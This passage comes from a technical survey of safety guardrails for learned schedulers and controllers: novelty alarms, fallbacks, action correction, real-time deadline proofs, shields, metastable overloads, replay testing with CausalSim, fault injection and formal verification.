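A check on inputs can raise an alarm before any task slows down. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared this check with two other warning signals in tests on video streaming. The learned controller, Pensieve, picks the picture quality for each few seconds of video. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored.

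They trained Pensieve on each of six sets of network conditions, two recorded and four artificial, and tested it on all six. It beat the fallback whenever training and test conditions matched. In the 30 mismatched combinations it usually lost, and in some it did worse than choosing at random. The three warning signals were:

- *Novelty*: a separate model flags sequences of network speeds that are unlike the training data.
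- *Disagreement between policies*: five controllers, trained from different random starting weights, recommend different actions.
- *Disagreement between value estimates*: five networks give different estimates of the future reward under one policy.

Rotman and colleagues required repeated alarms before switching to the fallback, three in a row for novelty detection, so that brief noise would not trigger it. They also set the thresholds so that all three methods performed equally well in familiar conditions. There, the methods did better than the fallback but worse than Pensieve alone, because false alarms sometimes replaced Pensieve with the weaker fallback.

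In unfamiliar conditions, every signal improved the average, median and worst results. Disagreement between policies was by far the weakest signal, and the average result with it was still worse than random choice. This is probably because several different policies can be equally good, so they disagree even in familiar conditions and the threshold has to be loose. A processor scheduler would probably have the same problem, since five copies of Core_Net could easily pick five different idle cores, all of them acceptable choices.

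The novelty signal gave the best average performance and the best worst case. Disagreement between value estimates gave the highest peaks, because it let Pensieve continue in new conditions that it could handle. For a scheduler on a shared machine, the novelty signal seems preferable because it is safer. Its model also trained fastest, in under eight seconds, while the ensembles needed about eight hours for each policy and four for each value network.

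A novelty check took about 0.5 milliseconds, while the other two signals took 3 and 4. The check would use a quarter of a 2-millisecond time slice, which is too long to repeat for every task, but a scheduler could run it twice a second. It might well detect the ever-growing running totals that Zhao and colleagues feed to their networks.

As with retraining triggers, false alarms add up when checks are frequent. At 1% a check, 400 independent checks have a 98% chance of producing at least one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the false-alarm rate over the whole run. It accumulates evidence in a running score, M, and at step k of a run of at most K steps it raises an alarm if

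M ≥ a^(K−k) / α,

where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and a controls how strict the early steps are. In the default setting, K is 400 and the threshold starts about 55 times higher than it ends. With α at 1%, an alarm at the start would need a score of about 5,460, and one at the end a score of 100. The tests covered three systems and a policy for controlling robots, so the method's value for schedulers is unproven.

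### Correcting individual actions

A fallback replaces all of the controller's decisions, including the good ones. The alternative is to check each action and change only those that would break a rule. *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024) applies this approach to a simulated company network with a headquarters and three branches. A learned controller proposes how to split the traffic between each pair of sites across a private line and an internet connection. A control barrier function, a rule that keeps a system within safe limits, then corrects any split that would overload a link.

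Suppose one pair of sites has 12 megabits of traffic a second, and no one else is using the links. The private line can carry 6 and the internet connection 15. If the controller sends 60% over the private line, that line receives 7.2 and overflows. The nearest safe choice is to send 50%. In general, the correction looks for

the action a′ closest to a, such that no link carries more than its capacity,

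where a is the controller's original choice. Dinh and colleagues search for a′ by trying 20,000 random variations of a. If none is safe, they use the one that overloads the links least, so they call the result only "quasi-guaranteed" to be safe.

The network rejected no traffic, even during training, when an on-policy learner was combined with the best of three search methods. Without the search's correction, exploration caused congestion and rejected traffic. The search took less than 0.1 seconds on a GPU and more than 11 seconds on a CPU, and both would be far too slow for placing tasks on cores.

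A safe action can still be a poor one. In the example, the corrected split fills the private line completely, which makes the simulator's delay, 1 / (capacity − load), infinite. The reward discourages heavily loaded links, but limiting load to somewhat below full capacity would be more direct.

The larger obstacle for a processor scheduler is that correcting an action requires knowing what it will do. A network controller can add up the traffic on each link before it acts, but a scheduler rarely knows how long a task will run, so it can't tell whether placing the task on a given core will delay others. It can still enforce rules about things it can count.

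Fox, De Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Performing Load Balancing under Constraints*, describe a rule for servers that should receive only a limited share of requests. The load balancer keeps a record of its last k choices and skips any server that has exceeded its share of them. With k = 50 and a share of 20%, a server that has received more than 10 of the last 50 requests gets no more until enough older ones drop out of the record. They argue that the rule becomes reliable when k is large enough. It needs little more than this short record and a few counters.

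Fox and colleagues also warn that a system learning the right penalties while it runs may have to try policies that break the rules. With a fixed penalty like that of Mao and colleagues, the controller must also trigger the fallback many times before learning to avoid it. Correction, by contrast, prevents forbidden actions from the first decision onward.

An even simpler safeguard is to give the controller no way to express a forbidden action. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) loads a set of scheduling policies into Linux in advance, after the kernel has checked them all. A small language model then picks one by number, and the switch takes about a microsecond. In 16 of 48 trials, the model gave an answer that wasn't a valid number. When the researchers selected an empty slot to imitate this fault, all 60,217 scheduling calls went to Linux's default method of choosing a core, and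 nothing crashed.

This protects the kernel from invalid choices but not from poor ones. With a stronger prompt, this model and two larger ones always gave valid numbers, but each gave the same number under high and low load. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh designed another guard that could reset the choice from inside the kernel, but they haven't built it.

### What the sched_ext watchdog catches

sched_ext already has a fallback, since the kernel returns all tasks to the default scheduler if one stalls. To detect stalls, the kernel records when each task becomes ready to run, and a watchdog periodically looks for any that have waited too long. The patch that added it, *sched_ext: Implement runnable task stall watchdog*, also has the kernel's regular timer check that the watchdog itself isn't stuck.

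Heo's original patch sets a generous default limit of 30 seconds on how long a task may wait, which a scheduler's developer can shorten but not extend. Heo's patch *Make watchdog sub-sched aware* (2026) gives each nested scheduler its own limit and sets the time between scans to half the shortest limit. If the shortest limit is 30 seconds, scans run every 15 seconds, so a stall could last almost 45 seconds before a scan found it.

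The watchdog catches a scheduler that loses a task or starves it completely, but not one that merely performs badly. For example, the average wait of 1.7 seconds under Zhao and colleagues' latency policy on Workload 4 is far below the limit. A policy could make every program on a desktop computer freeze for two seconds at a time without triggering the watchdog.

It can also flag a policy that is working as intended. Under FIFO, the average function on the same workload waited about 73 seconds. An operator might accept that wait to save money on overnight work, but it would count as a failure under a 30-second limit.

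Real-time tasks, rather than the scheduler, sometimes cause a stall. They rank above sched_ext tasks and can occupy a core indefinitely, while the tasks below them wait and the watchdog's clock runs. Kernel developers responded with a deadline server, which reserves some processor time for sched_ext tasks. Heo (2026) wrote that this server does not guarantee that sched_ext will always run eventually, in reply to a developer who had assumed it would.

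An operator can reduce the possible damage by giving a learned scheduler fewer tasks. The Linux kernel documentation describes a partial mode in which sched_ext manages only the programs set to use it, and the default scheduler manages the rest. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh ran their tests in this mode. The default scheduler's tasks take precedence in this mode, so the programs under test get only the processor time left over.

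### Late alarms, weak fallbacks and conflicting guardrails

Detecting harm earlier usually means more false alarms. Averaging tail latency over a minute reduces noise but lets a bad policy run for most of that minute. The last safeguard in SOL's clock-speed agent uses measurements from the previous 100 seconds. A window that long is reasonable when the harm is wasted electricity, but not when a robot could miss a deadline.

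The fallback may be a poor policy for the new workload. Sending each request to the shortest queue is the best rule when all servers are equally fast, but Fox and colleagues point out that when speeds differ, it is better to compare each queue's length divided by its server's speed. In the simulation by Mao and colleagues, speeds ranged from 0.15 to 1.05. Their shortest-queue fallback would send a request to the slowest server if it had two requests (2/0.15 ≈ 13 units of waiting) and the fastest had six (6/1.05 ≈ 6 units).

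But the better rule needs accurate speeds, and one of the three workload changes shuffled them. A crude fallback can be safer because it relies on fewer facts that might have changed. Mao and colleagues ask only that the fallback bring the system back to safety, which is enough if it runs for a few seconds at a time.

A fallback can run for much longer if its threshold is wrong for the new load. As with retraining triggers, comparing the controller with a heuristic is more reliable than using a fixed limit. Mao and colleagues suggest having the heuristic handle part of the same traffic, which is easy for a large service. A single machine would have to alternate between the controller and the heuristic, and the load might change from one turn to the next.

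Saxena and colleagues warn that guardrails can also work against each other. Suppose 30 tasks share a core and each switch between tasks takes 0.1 milliseconds. One guardrail halves the time slice if a task waits more than 100 milliseconds for its next turn. Another doubles the slice if switching takes more than 4% of the core's time.

| Time slice | Wait for the next turn | Time spent switching | Result |
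|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 119 ms | 2.4% | The first guardrail halves the slice |
| 2 ms | 61 ms | 4.8% | The second guardrail doubles the slice |
| 3 ms | 90 ms | 3.2% | Neither guardrail acts |

The slice would alternate between 4 and 2 milliseconds indefinitely, although 3 would satisfy both rules. Each guardrail works correctly on its own, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. An operator could rank the guardrails, enforce a pause after each correction, or switch control to a single fallback after repeated violations of either rule. No published study has tested any of these remedies on a learned scheduler.

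## Using learned controllers where deadlines matter

Most guardrails act only after a queue has grown or a task has waited too long. That is too late for a program that must send a robot's motors a new command every few milliseconds.

Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it counts as a failure, as when a car's brakes respond too late. A deadline is soft if missing it only lowers quality, as when a video skips a frame. Many machines run tasks with both kinds of deadline on the same processor. Their schedulers have to meet every hard deadline and then miss as few soft ones as possible.

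### Why good percentiles are not enough

Suppose a control program runs 50 times a second and must finish each run within 20 milliseconds. An average run time of 5 milliseconds doesn't show how long the slowest runs take. Even if 99% of runs finish on time, the program misses a deadline every two seconds on average. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler that met 99.8% of hard deadlines in simulation with its safety check switched off. They point out that this result does not guarantee that deadlines will be met. At 50 runs a second, the same rate would mean a miss every ten seconds on average.

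Longer tests help only partly, because they cover only the conditions that occur during them, and the workload may shift afterwards. A guarantee requires an upper limit on how long each task can run, known as its worst-case execution time, and a proof that the schedule meets every deadline even if every task takes that long.

The best-known proof of this kind concerns earliest deadline first (EDF), which always runs the waiting task whose deadline is closest. Suppose tasks are independent and repeat at fixed periods, each must finish before its next period begins, and preemption takes no time. On one core, EDF then meets every deadline if

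Σ Cᵢ / Tᵢ ≤ 1,

where Cᵢ is the worst-case time of task i and Tᵢ is its period. The sum is the share of the core that the tasks need. If it exceeds 1, no scheduler can guarantee every deadline.

| Task | Worst-case time | Period | Share of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 0.3 ms | 1 ms | 30% |
| Sensor processing | 1 ms | 4 ms | 25% |
| Path planning | 2.5 ms | 10 ms | 25% |
| Total | | | 80% |

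This set passes. Suppose a learned controller on the same core makes one decision every millisecond. If each decision takes 135 microseconds, as a placement did in Zhao and colleagues' scheduler, the controller uses 13.5% of the core and raises the total to 93.5%, which still passes.

But inference time varies. Mendes, Souto and Diniz (2024), in *Enhancing Adaptive Mixed-Criticality Scheduling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a small network 1,000 times on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Decisions took 1.2 milliseconds on average, and for their simulations they assumed that only about one in 100,000 would take longer than 2 milliseconds. If slow decisions in the example above exceeded the average by the same ratio, they would take 225 microseconds, or 22.5% of the core, which would bring the total to 102.5%, and the set would fail. Even 225 microseconds would be an estimate,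 since 1,000 runs can't establish a worst case.

One remedy is to make decisions less often. With one decision every 10 milliseconds, the slower decision time adds only 2.25% overhead. Another is to do the learning and scheduling in advance. *Improving Mixed-Criticality Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an offline scheduler for jobs with two levels of importance.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a learned policy will meet deadlines if it picks the order of tasks itself, because the proof applies only to EDF. If such a policy let path planning run for its full 2.5 milliseconds without interruption, motor control would miss two deadlines in a row, even though the tasks need only 80% of the core's time.

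### A robot that stumbled

Linux's default scheduler is designed for fairness and runs no such test. *ConfigBot* (Dwivedula, Modak and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind the robot example in the LDOS article for SIGOPS. The experiments mainly used Spot, Boston Dynamics's four-legged robot. Its navigation program should issue a velocity command at least 35 times a second, or about every 29 milliseconds. Under default settings, restricting the number of processor cores or starting an object-detection program cut the rate by up to two-thirds. Spot stumbled and paused, and another robot with limited resources collided with obstacles.

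One late command probably does no harm, so this requirement is softer than a hard deadline. A long run of late commands can still cause a collision.

ConfigBot tries to prevent this by limiting each program's processor time and dropping some of the messages between programs. It uses Bayesian optimization rather than reinforcement learning, fitting a model to the results of the settings tried so far and using that model to choose the next ones. Each trial lasts about 5 seconds. The developer states which programs must meet a target, and ConfigBot looks for settings that meet those targets and then give the other programs as much as possible.

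Dwivedula and colleagues tested three navigation programs alongside object detection. The table gives the share of time that each one met its requirement.

| Settings | Basic navigation | Intermediate | Rough terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Tuned for basic navigation | 100% | 85.7% | 69.2% |
| Tuned for intermediate navigation | 100% | 100% | 45.3% |
| Tuned for rough terrain | 99.4% | 4.4% | 96.0% |

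Settings tuned for the rough-terrain program, which needs the most computing power, worked for the basic program but failed almost completely for the intermediate one. Careful tuning is therefore not enough if the settings stay fixed, because a robot may change programs during a single trip. In one test, Spot walked outdoors and switched from basic to rough-terrain navigation. ConfigBot's monitors detected the new program within about two seconds of its start, soon enough to load stored settings or begin a new search.

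ConfigBot offers no guarantee, though. Its best settings for rough terrain still failed 4% of the time, and some of the settings it tries during a search break the requirement. If the robot is doing a critical task and can't pause, ConfigBot postpones the search, stops non-essential programs and gives their processor time to the essential ones.

### Letting the controller choose only among safe options

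A controller can explore without missing hard deadlines if it can choose only safe actions. In *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) tested two such restrictions, which they call shields. The simpler one applies earliest deadline first (EDF) to the hard tasks and allows soft tasks to run only when no hard task is waiting. The other allows any choice that leaves enough time to meet every future hard deadline.

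Suppose a hard job needs at most 2 milliseconds and is due in 4, while a soft job needs 2 milliseconds and is due in 2. No other hard job is about to arrive. The EDF shield runs the hard job first, so the soft job misses its deadline. The looser shield lets the controller run the soft job first, and both finish on time.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network with no shield and a very high penalty for missing hard deadlines. It still missed some in six of the eight simulated systems that had hard tasks. With either shield, it missed none. Compared with the EDF shield, the looser shield led to a lower total penalty for missed soft deadlines in six systems, the same in one and a higher one in another. However, the looser shield needs an advance calculation that becomes impractical with many hard tasks, so the EDF shield is a sensible choice for large systems.

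Shields also limit what a controller can learn. In one example, a hard task occupies the first 2 of every 4 time units. A soft task arrives every 3 units, needs up to 2 units of processing and must finish within 2 units of arriving. The scheduler can be sure of completing only one soft job in four, so the controller collects reliable data on the soft task's length much more slowly than it could without the hard task.

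### Adjusting time budgets

Mendes and colleagues let the controller change how much time each task may use, but leave the order of tasks to fixed priorities. Their method suits mixed-criticality systems, such as those in cars and aircraft, which run vital and less vital programs on one core. Each task has a time budget based on how long it usually takes. Vital tasks also have a safe worst-case time, which can be much longer. If a vital task exceeds its budget, the scheduler drops all less vital work until the processor is idle. Larger budgets would make this rarer, but raising too many would leave too little time for other tasks.

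Each action raises one budget by 10% and lowers two others by 5%. Before applying it, the software checks every vital task against limits that engineers calculated at design time. The first check is

B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ Bⱼ ≤ R,

where B is the task's new budget and R is the longest it could take to finish under the original budgets. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, with period Tⱼ and new budget Bⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up, and they give the number of times that task j could run before the vital task finishes.

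Suppose a vital task and two higher-priority tasks each have a budget of 2 milliseconds, and each higher-priority task can run once before the vital task finishes. R is then 6. Raising the vital task's budget by 10%, to 2.2, and lowering the others by 5%, to 1.9, keeps R at 6, so the change passes. If the other two had budgets of only 1 millisecond, the same percentage changes would raise R from 4 to 4.1, and the software would reject them. A second check uses the worst-case times to confirm that vital tasks also meet their deadlines if the scheduler has to drop the less vital work.

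The controller runs at the lowest priority, so even a slow decision can't delay another task. In simulations of car software, it reduced dropped jobs by a factor of at least 1.5, and typically by a factor of hundreds. Mendes and colleagues describe the smallest reduction as at least 50%, but a factor of 1.5 is a reduction of one-third. The typical results probably overstate the benefit too, because the researchers set the initial budgets unusually low to make overruns frequent enough to study, and reported the best of nine trained models for each set of tasks.

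### Checking a proposed schedule

Blanco and colleagues give the learned scheduler more freedom. Their simulated machine has six chips that run neural networks, some with hard deadlines and some for customers with soft ones. Engineers first build a reference schedule that meets every hard deadline even if each task takes its worst-case time. Every 5 milliseconds, the learned scheduler proposes what each chip should do next, and a checker accepts the proposal only if it meets four conditions:

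- It puts each task on a suitable chip, one at a time and in a valid order.
- Every hard job that it completes is on time.
- It finishes at least the hard work that the reference schedule would have finished by then.
- It doesn't delay later hard work that depends on its results.

If a proposal fails the check, the machine discards its soft work and follows the reference schedule for that interval. If it passes, the machine can still follow the rest of the reference schedule unchanged. Because this holds for every proposal, even a bad learned policy cannot cause a missed hard deadline.

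Suppose the reference schedule runs a hard job from 0 to 2 milliseconds, the job is due at 6 milliseconds, and the check covers the first 5 milliseconds. The learned scheduler may run a soft job first, provided that the hard job finishes by 5 milliseconds and no hard job after it needs its result sooner.

When a soft request arrived every 10 milliseconds on average, the learned scheduler met 81.4% of soft deadlines, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. When requests arrived a quarter as often, its lead shrank to about 1.5 percentage points. Every scheduler without its own guarantee ran behind the same checker, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

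Blanco and colleagues also addressed the variation in inference time by limiting the network's input to 64 tasks at once, without ever excluding hard tasks. This limit caps the network's running time at an estimated 38 microseconds, or 0.76% of each interval.

Under this design, a surge in soft requests can lower quality without endangering hard deadlines, because the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about soft requests. Before the machine can accept a new hard task, engineers or software must find a new reference schedule that includes it. If they can't find one, the machine rejects the task.

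### Tests on real boards

Pivezhandi, Saifullah and Jannesari (2026), in *HiDVFS*, ran a learned controller on three small computers of the kind that go into robots and other devices. It chooses the number of cores and their clock speed for programs that run in parallel, with soft deadlines. Among other safeguards, a formula gives the number of dedicated cores that a demanding program needs:

m = ⌈(C − L) / (D − L)⌉

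C is the total work, L is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, and D is the deadline. A program with 40 milliseconds of work, a 10-millisecond chain and a 20-millisecond deadline needs (C − L)/(D − L) = (40 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 3 cores.

When restricted to options that passed this test, the controller missed no deadlines set 25% longer than the fastest measured time. It used 15% less energy than running at top speed on one board and 18% less on another. A fixed intermediate speed would have saved 8% on the first board without any learning. *Energy-Efficient Computation with DVFS using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Task Systems* (2024) describes an earlier controller inside the Linux kernel that saved 3% to 10% of power, also with soft deadlines.

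A separate test shows why hard guarantees are difficult on this hardware. Pivezhandi and colleagues ran a vital task with a 15.1-millisecond deadline at the highest priority. On its own group of cores, it took about 10.1 milliseconds and never missed its deadline. They then put it in a group with less important work and set the group's clock to its lowest speed. Because the cores in a group share one clock speed, the vital task took 182.9 milliseconds and missed every deadline despite its priority. A learned controller that slowed that group to save energy would have the same effect.

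| Work | Hard guarantee | Main assumptions | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busatto-Gaston and colleagues | All hard deadlines, even while learning | One core, independent tasks, known maximum running times | Simulation |
| Mendes and colleagues | All vital deadlines | One core, safe worst-case times for vital tasks | Simulation, with decisions timed on a Raspberry Pi |
| Blanco and colleagues | All hard deadlines of accepted tasks | Safe worst-case times, a valid reference schedule, a cap on the scheduler's own running time | Simulation |
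| Pivezhandi and colleagues | None | Future running times resemble measured ones | Three real boards |

The three systems with proofs ran only in simulation, and the one that ran on real boards has no hard guarantee. The proofs all depend on safe worst-case execution times. Researchers can set these times themselves in a simulation, but on a real machine they have to establish them for every clock speed and every combination of programs that might run together.

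### Overloads that outlast their cause

Large online services rarely have hard deadlines, but missed soft deadlines can build up into an outage. When a request takes too long, the client often sends it again. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can normally handle 300 requests a second. It receives 280 and runs well until a brief fault slows it down. Requests then time out and clients resend each one, which doubles the load to 560. The service can't recover even after the fault is gone.

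Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for such cases. In the example, if every request goes out twice, the load drops below 300 requests a second only when clients make fewer than 150 new ones. Between 150 and 300 new requests a second, the service can run normally or stay overloaded, depending on whether something has recently disturbed it. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes an overloaded server that still has full queues and does almost no useful work long after the original cause has gone.

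Metastable failures are rare but serious. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, an earlier study classed at least four of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages in a decade as metastable. It also found that repeated requests helped sustain more than half of all the incidents it examined. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, notes that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of other failures.

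A learned load balancer could plausibly contribute to a metastable failure. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2021) notes that Bronson and colleagues include the behaviour of load-balancing algorithms among the triggers. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) summarizes the prevailing account, which divides these failures into four classes according to whether the trigger adds work or reduces capacity, and whether the sustaining effect adds work or reduces capacity. Poor exploratory decisions could waste enough capacity to start an overload. The simulated proxy that duplicated every slow request shows how a policy could then sustain the overload by adding work.

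The usual remedy is load shedding, which means rejecting some requests so that the rest finish before their clients give up. Li, Zha and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to do this from existing logs, so it didn't have to explore on an overloaded service. They ran it in a Java computing service and report that it reacted faster than hand-written rules and balanced throughput and tail latency better.

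Metastable failures are rare, so ordinary logs may contain few examples of the condition the controller is supposed to end. An operator would probably need to overload a test system deliberately to collect enough examples.

A service can also protect its most important requests from a learned controller's mistakes. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (2026) describes a guard for services that run machine-learning models. The guard reserves part of the service's capacity for one class of customers and handles their requests first. The learned controller can distribute only the remaining capacity, so its errors affect the other customers.

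### Approval, and harm so far

A safety approval normally applies to a particular version of a program, and a controller that keeps learning soon becomes a different version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of the same year lets the maker of a medical device describe future changes to its model in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. For road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess, before releasing a software update, whether it affects safety or approved systems. A scheduler that changed its own weights on the road would bypass that assessment.

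Mendes et al. and Blanco et al. avoid most of this problem by training the controller before use and keeping it fixed afterwards. Their proofs also make approval easier in principle, because an assessor could concentrate on the small checker and the worst-case times instead of the neural network. *Adaptive Real-Time Scheduling Algorithms for Embedded Systems*, a 2025 survey, still lists certifiable adaptive schedulers as a direction for future research.

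Most of the documented harm comes from conventional software. Repeated requests have prolonged real outages, and robots stumbled and hit obstacles in tests under default Linux settings. The LDOS team's warning that learned policies could make catastrophic decisions is a projection. None of these works reports an accident or outage caused by a learned scheduler, but none describes a learned scheduler managing hard deadlines in a commercial product either, so the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety.

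## Testing reliability before and after release

To find out whether a learned scheduler is reliable, an operator has to try to make it fail. Ideally, the first tests can't harm anyone, and real work is put at risk only after the scheduler passes them. In rough order, the operator can replay recorded workloads, alter them deliberately, repeat the training, inject faults, run the scheduler without acting on its decisions, release it to a few machines, and monitor it for as long as it runs.

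### Replaying recorded work

Replay feeds a recorded workload, called a trace, to the controller in a simulator or on a test machine. The trace should not have been used in training, and one from a later month is a harder and more useful test than one from the next hour of the same day. The operator can run several heuristics on the same arrivals, so replay is an easy way to catch a controller that has memorized its training data or performs worse than the default. Replay showed that Zhao and colleagues' latency policy fell short of CFS.

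Replaying a trace doesn't test a new scheduler under conditions missing from the trace. The results can also be misleading for conditions the trace includes, because the old scheduler's decisions helped produce it.

Suppose a program computes for 2 milliseconds, reads from a disk for 5 and then repeats. Under the old scheduler it also waited 3 milliseconds for a core each time, so in the trace it wakes every 10 milliseconds and uses 20% of a core. A scheduler that removed the wait would let it wake every 7 milliseconds and use 29%. Three such programs on one core could need up to 86% of it, but a replay of the trace would keep waking them at the old times and show a load of 60%. The more a new scheduler reduces waiting, the more the replay understates the load.

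Load balancing tests have a similar problem when they replay recorded job times. Suppose a job took 10 milliseconds on a fast server, and a new policy would send it to a server half as fast. The job would take 20 milliseconds there, but the replay would still count 10, so it would show no slowdown from sending jobs to the slowest servers.

### CausalSim and the Puffer trials

The best evidence of how misleading replay can be comes from video streaming. Puffer, a research site that streams video to the public, randomly assigns each viewing session to one of several algorithms for choosing picture quality. Francis Yan and colleagues reported its first large trial in 2020. Sophisticated algorithms, including learned ones, had done well in simulators, but with real viewers they had difficulty outperforming a simple rule based on how much video the player had stored.

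Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, examined one reason such simulations go wrong. A streaming trace records how fast each piece of video downloaded. That speed depends partly on the size the algorithm chose, since a small download may finish before the connection reaches full speed. Ordinary replay treats the speed as a fixed property of the network.

To measure simulation error, the researchers who developed CausalSim took more than 230,000 video-streaming sessions from Puffer, left out one algorithm at a time, and tried to predict its performance from the other algorithms' sessions. An ordinary replay simulator misjudged the share of time that videos stalled by 49% to 68%. A neural network trained to predict the system's next state did no better overall, with errors of 29% to 187%. CausalSim's errors were 2% to 28%.

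CausalSim treats each recorded value as the product of an action and a hidden condition:

m = F(a, u)

Here m is the recorded value, such as download speed, a is the action taken, and u is the hidden condition, such as the capacity of the connection. To simulate a different action a′, CausalSim estimates u from the trace and then calculates F(a′, u).

The difficulty is to estimate u without mixing in the effect of the algorithm. Because Puffer assigned sessions at random, the hidden conditions should have the same distribution under every algorithm. One network therefore estimates u, while a second tries to guess from u which algorithm was running. The training loss for the simulator is

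(prediction error)² − κ × (the second network's loss),

where κ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss is low when the predictions fit the data and the second network guesses badly. If it can do no better than chance, the estimate of u contains little information about the algorithm.

Alomar and colleagues then tried the method on live traffic. The BOLA1 algorithm had stalled 82% more than the simple rule. They tested over 150 combinations of algorithm and settings in CausalSim in two days and picked a new version of BOLA1. Ordinary replay predicted that this version would stall 34% more than the simple rule. CausalSim predicted that the simple rule would stall 58% more than the new version. With real viewers, the simple rule stalled 43% more, so an engineer who trusted ordinary replay would have rejected the better algorithm. Only one new version went live, so this result doesn't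 show how often replay picks the wrong algorithm.

CausalSim was also tested on a simulated load balancer with eight servers of different speeds, where neither the speeds nor the job sizes were known. Its median error in predicting latency was 27%, compared with 468% for the neural network. An error of 27% is still too large for choosing between two schedulers that differ by 10%. On Puffer, CausalSim ranked two similar algorithms in the wrong order.

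The method needs data from a randomized trial of several policies, and Alomar and colleagues recommend collecting fresh data when the system changes significantly. Like LCPO, the method assumes that the controller's actions don't affect outside conditions. On a single Linux machine, an operator could use sched_ext to load a randomly chosen scheduler each hour, although a backlog left by one scheduler would worsen the next one's results.

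### Changing the workload deliberately

A trace contains only past conditions, so the next test uses an altered version. The operator can raise the arrival rate, change the mix of tasks or add a competing program to find out where performance collapses.

In *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices* (2026), Saxena, Vipat and colleagues tested applications made of many small services that call one another. In a simulated social network with fixed resources, raising one type of request from 500 to 600 a second increased its 99th-percentile latency from 77 to 130 milliseconds. Going from 700 to 800 increased it tenfold. This sharp rise began at about 700 requests a second when that type ran alone, but at 400 when two other types ran beside it. Testing one request type at a time would therefore have put the safe limit for the mixed load 75% too high.

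They tested a learned autoscaler in the same way. *Autothrottle* (2022) reports that this controller used up to 26% less processor capacity than the best alternative. The new test replayed an hour of bursty traffic based on Alibaba's records, and the request rate changed after 32 minutes. The application soon exceeded its latency limit, but the controller didn't detect the problem until 36 minutes and added capacity at 38. By then, queued requests were keeping latency high.

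Recovery needs testing as well, because an overload can outlast its cause. After an overload test, the operator should reduce the load to its normal level and measure how long latency takes to return to normal. An hour-long test is too short to reveal some failures, such as catastrophic forgetting, which may appear only after days of one workload followed by the return of another. Tests that change the workload deliberately also cannot cover shifts that nobody anticipated.

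### Repeating the training and injecting faults

Two training runs with the same settings and data can produce one good policy and one bad one, because the initial weights and exploratory actions are random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so repeating the training with different seeds gives some idea of how often training produces a bad policy.

Training with only a few random seeds gives weak evidence that a method is reliable. If one training run in five produces a bad policy, there is a 33% chance that five runs all succeed and an 11% chance that ten do. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 20 fails, a researcher would need 59 successes in a row.

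Reporting only the best run biases the result upward. Suppose nine policies are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random noise, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best score will typically beat the average by about 7 points. An operator can choose the best of several policies, but should then measure it again on a new trace. Extra seeds can't expose a flaw that every run shares, such as a reward that encourages starving background work.

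Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the system, as SOL's designers did when they stalled their models and corrupted their readings. For a scheduler, useful faults include a frozen prediction process, queue lengths that are half a second out of date, and the sudden loss of a core. These tests show whether the monitor detects the problem and whether the fallback works soon enough. Ordinary tests may never trigger the fallback. The review *Machine Learning for Scheduling* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) cites a learned factory-style scheduler whose fallback never had to run in its tests.

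Small measurement errors can make a learned controller perform much worse. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested Orca, a learned controller that decides how much data a computer may have in transit across a network. When they added random noise of at most 5% to its delay measurements, Orca sometimes sent far too little data, even when the noisy measurements correctly indicated that the network was clear.

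### Proving properties instead of sampling them

An operator can test only a finite number of faults and workloads. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a stated property for every input in a given range. In 2021, a tool called whiRL applied this method to learned controllers for network congestion, video streaming and cluster scheduling. An engineer supplied a requirement and a description of how the system's state could change. The tool combined a neural network verifier with a search through possible sequences of states, and either proved the requirement or produced a counterexample. It proved some basic requirements and found violations of others.

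Verification that gives only a yes-or-no answer doesn't help much with repairing a controller. Yang and colleagues point out that if verification fails, the engineer has to train a new controller, which may fail again. Their system, C3, runs the verifier during training.

Orca multiplies the amount of data a standard heuristic allows by 2^(2a), where the learned output a lies between −1 and 1. It can therefore cut that amount to a quarter or quadruple it. A property in C3 specifies which outputs are acceptable for a range of recent measurements. For example, if delay has been high for some time, the controller must not increase the amount of data in transit. Another kind of property limits the effect of noise.

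The verifier takes a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If an input x lies within 0.5 ± 0.1 and a neuron computes 1.5 − 2x, the neuron's output must lie within 0.5 ± 0.2. In general, multiplying by a matrix M turns a range with centre b and half-width e into one with centre Mb and half-width |M|e, where |M| is M with the minus signs removed from its entries.

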